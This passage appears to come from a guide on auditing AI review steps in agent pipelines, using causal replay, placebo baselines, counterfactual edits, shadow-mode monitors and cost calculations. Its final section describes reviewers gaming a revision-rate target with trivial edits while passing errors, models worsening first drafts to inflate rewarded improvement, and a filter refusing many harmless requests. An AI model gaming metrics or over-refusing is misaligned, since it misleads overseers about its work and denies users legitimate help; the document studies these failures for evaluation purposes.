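*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this kind of causal replay to test whether one model can find and fix the decisive mistake in another's failed run. In the runs, agents issue refunds and correct stock records in a simulated retail office. The system restores the moment before a chosen step by re-executing the earlier actions and checking that every result matches the original. It then replaces one action and lets the original agent continue from there five times.

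An agent might succeed on a second try without help, so the score subtracts the success rate of a placebo. In the placebo, the system repeats the agent's own action at the same step, and the agent again continues five times. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the replacement action and one of five with its own, the replacement earns 80 minus 20, or 60 points. Grok 4.7 had the highest average of the 13 models, 51.3 points, but the test could not reliably separate it from the others.

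Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs as they happened, without knowing whether the agent would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst of five at live supervision. A replay that tells the reviewer the draft is wrong may therefore overestimate how useful the review is. Including successful runs in the sample also lets the team see how often the review damages them.

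To test self-review, the team could fork each run at the point where the agent first has a complete solution. One branch includes the usual review, another skips it, and a third gives the agent a critique from a different run. The team could continue each branch five times and calculate its success rate. They should then compare the branches within each run, because the five continuations share a starting point and don't count as five independent tasks.

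The steps after the review need to be rerun in every branch, including the one that keeps the review. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that redoing one step also redoes every random choice after it, so even an irrelevant step can seem to have changed the outcome. Comparing a new run without the review to the original recording would confuse this randomness with the review's effect. Shah also uses simulated tools so that a replay doesn't send a second email or issue another refund.

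A restored state can be incomplete without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed all the differences. The final grades matched throughout, and the agent was a fixed program, so the experiment doesn't show how much such gaps affect a language model. Even so, a team should first replay some runs unchanged and compare them with the originals.

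Some methods predict the result of a change without carrying it out. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reran programs after altering a step, but relied on predicted outcomes for its other three benchmarks. It also counted a step as responsible if any of three replacements led to success, with no placebo to account for recoveries that happened by chance. Both choices reduce the computation needed but weaken the evidence that the change caused the success.

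### Tasks with no single right answer

For an essay or a design, judges can compare the draft with the final version without knowing which is which. A preference for the final version counts as a repair, a preference for the draft counts as a breakage, and McNemar's test works as before. The judges should answer specific questions, such as which version supports its claims better, because a revision can read more smoothly without improving the content.

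Another option is to change the facts and see whether the reviewer responds. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) did this with models that recommend cancer treatment. In some cases, Turk changed a tumour from positive to negative for HER2, a protein that certain drugs target, and the model had to drop those drugs to earn full marks. Turk wrote down the expected change for each type of edit before testing any model. GPT-5.4 ranked fourth of six for agreement with experts' treatment lists but last for responding to changed facts.

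A team could test a reviewer by taking a summary it has approved, changing a fact in the source so that the summary is now wrong, and submitting the same summary again. If the reviewer still approves it, it may not be using the source. In a separate test, the team could change only a fact that doesn't affect the summary, to see whether the reviewer rejects summaries for no good reason.

People who know the subject need to check the altered cases. When medical professionals reviewed 100 of Turk's test cases, they judged 37 medically incoherent, often because an edit removed an operation from one part of a patient's record but left signs of it elsewhere. A model that ignored such an edit may have been acting sensibly.

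### Step 4: decide by value

A review that produces more repairs than breakages may still not be worth keeping. For a review that revises drafts, the value per draft is

(repairs × value of a repair − breakages × cost of a breakage) / number of drafts − cost of computation and delay.

GPT-5.4-mini made 93 repairs and 66 breakages in 1,000 drafts. If a repair is worth $1 and a breakage costs $1, the review is worth 2.7 cents per draft before the cost of running it. If a breakage costs more than 1.41 times what a repair is worth (93/66), the review loses money even if it runs for free. A breakage could easily cost that much in a pipeline whose users check reviewed work less carefully. *ReplayRCA* applies a similar penalty in its scores, deducting 5 points each time a live supervisor intervenes.

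If the review only gives a verdict, the main cost is often the time people spend checking rejected drafts. The reviewer from step 2 flagged 94 of 1,000 drafts, and 30 of those were wrong. If it costs $2 for a person to check a draft and each error caught saves $10, checking the flagged drafts costs $188 and saves $300. Checking 94 random drafts would cost the same and save about $190, so the reviewer's verdicts are worth roughly $110 per 1,000 drafts. If the reviews cost more than 11 cents each, random spot checks are better.

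The table combines the results of the first three steps.

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and false alarms both close to zero | Approves everything | Add tests, sources or other outside evidence, or remove the step |
| Detection and false alarms about equal and well above zero | Rejects at random | Add outside evidence or change the reviewer; a different level of strictness won't help |
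| Good informedness, but too many false alarms | Recognises errors but is too strict | Require a checkable reason for each objection |
| Good informedness, but repairs no more common than with a new draft | Detects but cannot repair | Send rejected drafts to a person or a stronger model |
| Repairs exceed breakages, but a bare request does as well | The second attempt helps and the critique doesn't | Drop the critique and improve the first prompt |
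| Better than every condition except the equal-cost baseline | Works but is poor value | Spend the computation on extra drafts |
| Good informedness, more repairs than breakages, better than every alternative | Works | Keep it, and repeat the audit after any change of model or prompt |
| Intervals too wide to choose between diagnoses | Too little evidence | Grade more drafts, especially wrong ones |

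How much a second model improves review, a common remedy, depends on which model is added. In Song's experiment with seeded errors, one review by the author model in a new session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the author model. The combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A lightweight outside model did no better than the author model. Different models also make some of the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models which found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

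The team can try a new reviewer in shadow mode, where it judges real work but its verdicts have no effect. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare two ways of checking whether agents had followed a user's requirements. On the same runs, a program that checked each requirement caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke one, and a language model in shadow mode caught 59.0%.

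Every remedy also needs a test for false alarms. Chen and colleagues also designed a filter that blocked every harmful decision resulting from a planted instruction, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only harmful cases. But it refused 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

### When the measure becomes a target

Suppose a team decides that its review step must change at least 10% of drafts, and tunes the prompt or trains the model to meet this target. The reviewer can then learn to reach that revision rate by making trivial edits, such as replacing "utilise" with "use", while still letting every error through.

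Very small edits can be a sign of rubber-stamp review. When Bonagiri and colleagues ran Self-Refine on school maths problems, the repaired answers scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, and the method fixed only 5 of 171 errors. The experiment had no target for revisions, but a reviewer making trivial edits to meet one could produce the same pattern.

A minimum edit size would also be a poor target. Bonagiri's similarity score compares words position by position, so adding one word at the beginning can make an otherwise identical answer look completely different. Large edits can be justified or useless. On hard questions that required web searches, another method replaced almost all of the text and fixed 17.3% of the errors.

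A reviewer can reach a 100% detection rate by rejecting everything, and it can learn to recognise seeded errors if the team keeps reusing them. Informedness is harder to game, because approving everything or rejecting at random doesn't raise it. The repair rate can rise because the drafts have got worse, as happened when Cho and colleagues rewarded small models for the full improvement between their first and second answers.

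The revision rate is safer as a warning sign than as a goal. To judge the reviewer, the team can choose the audit sample only after the reviews have run, use new seeded errors each time, and keep both hidden from any person or program that tunes the prompts. It should also track the error rate of the drafts, because repairs can increase simply because the author model is making more mistakes.
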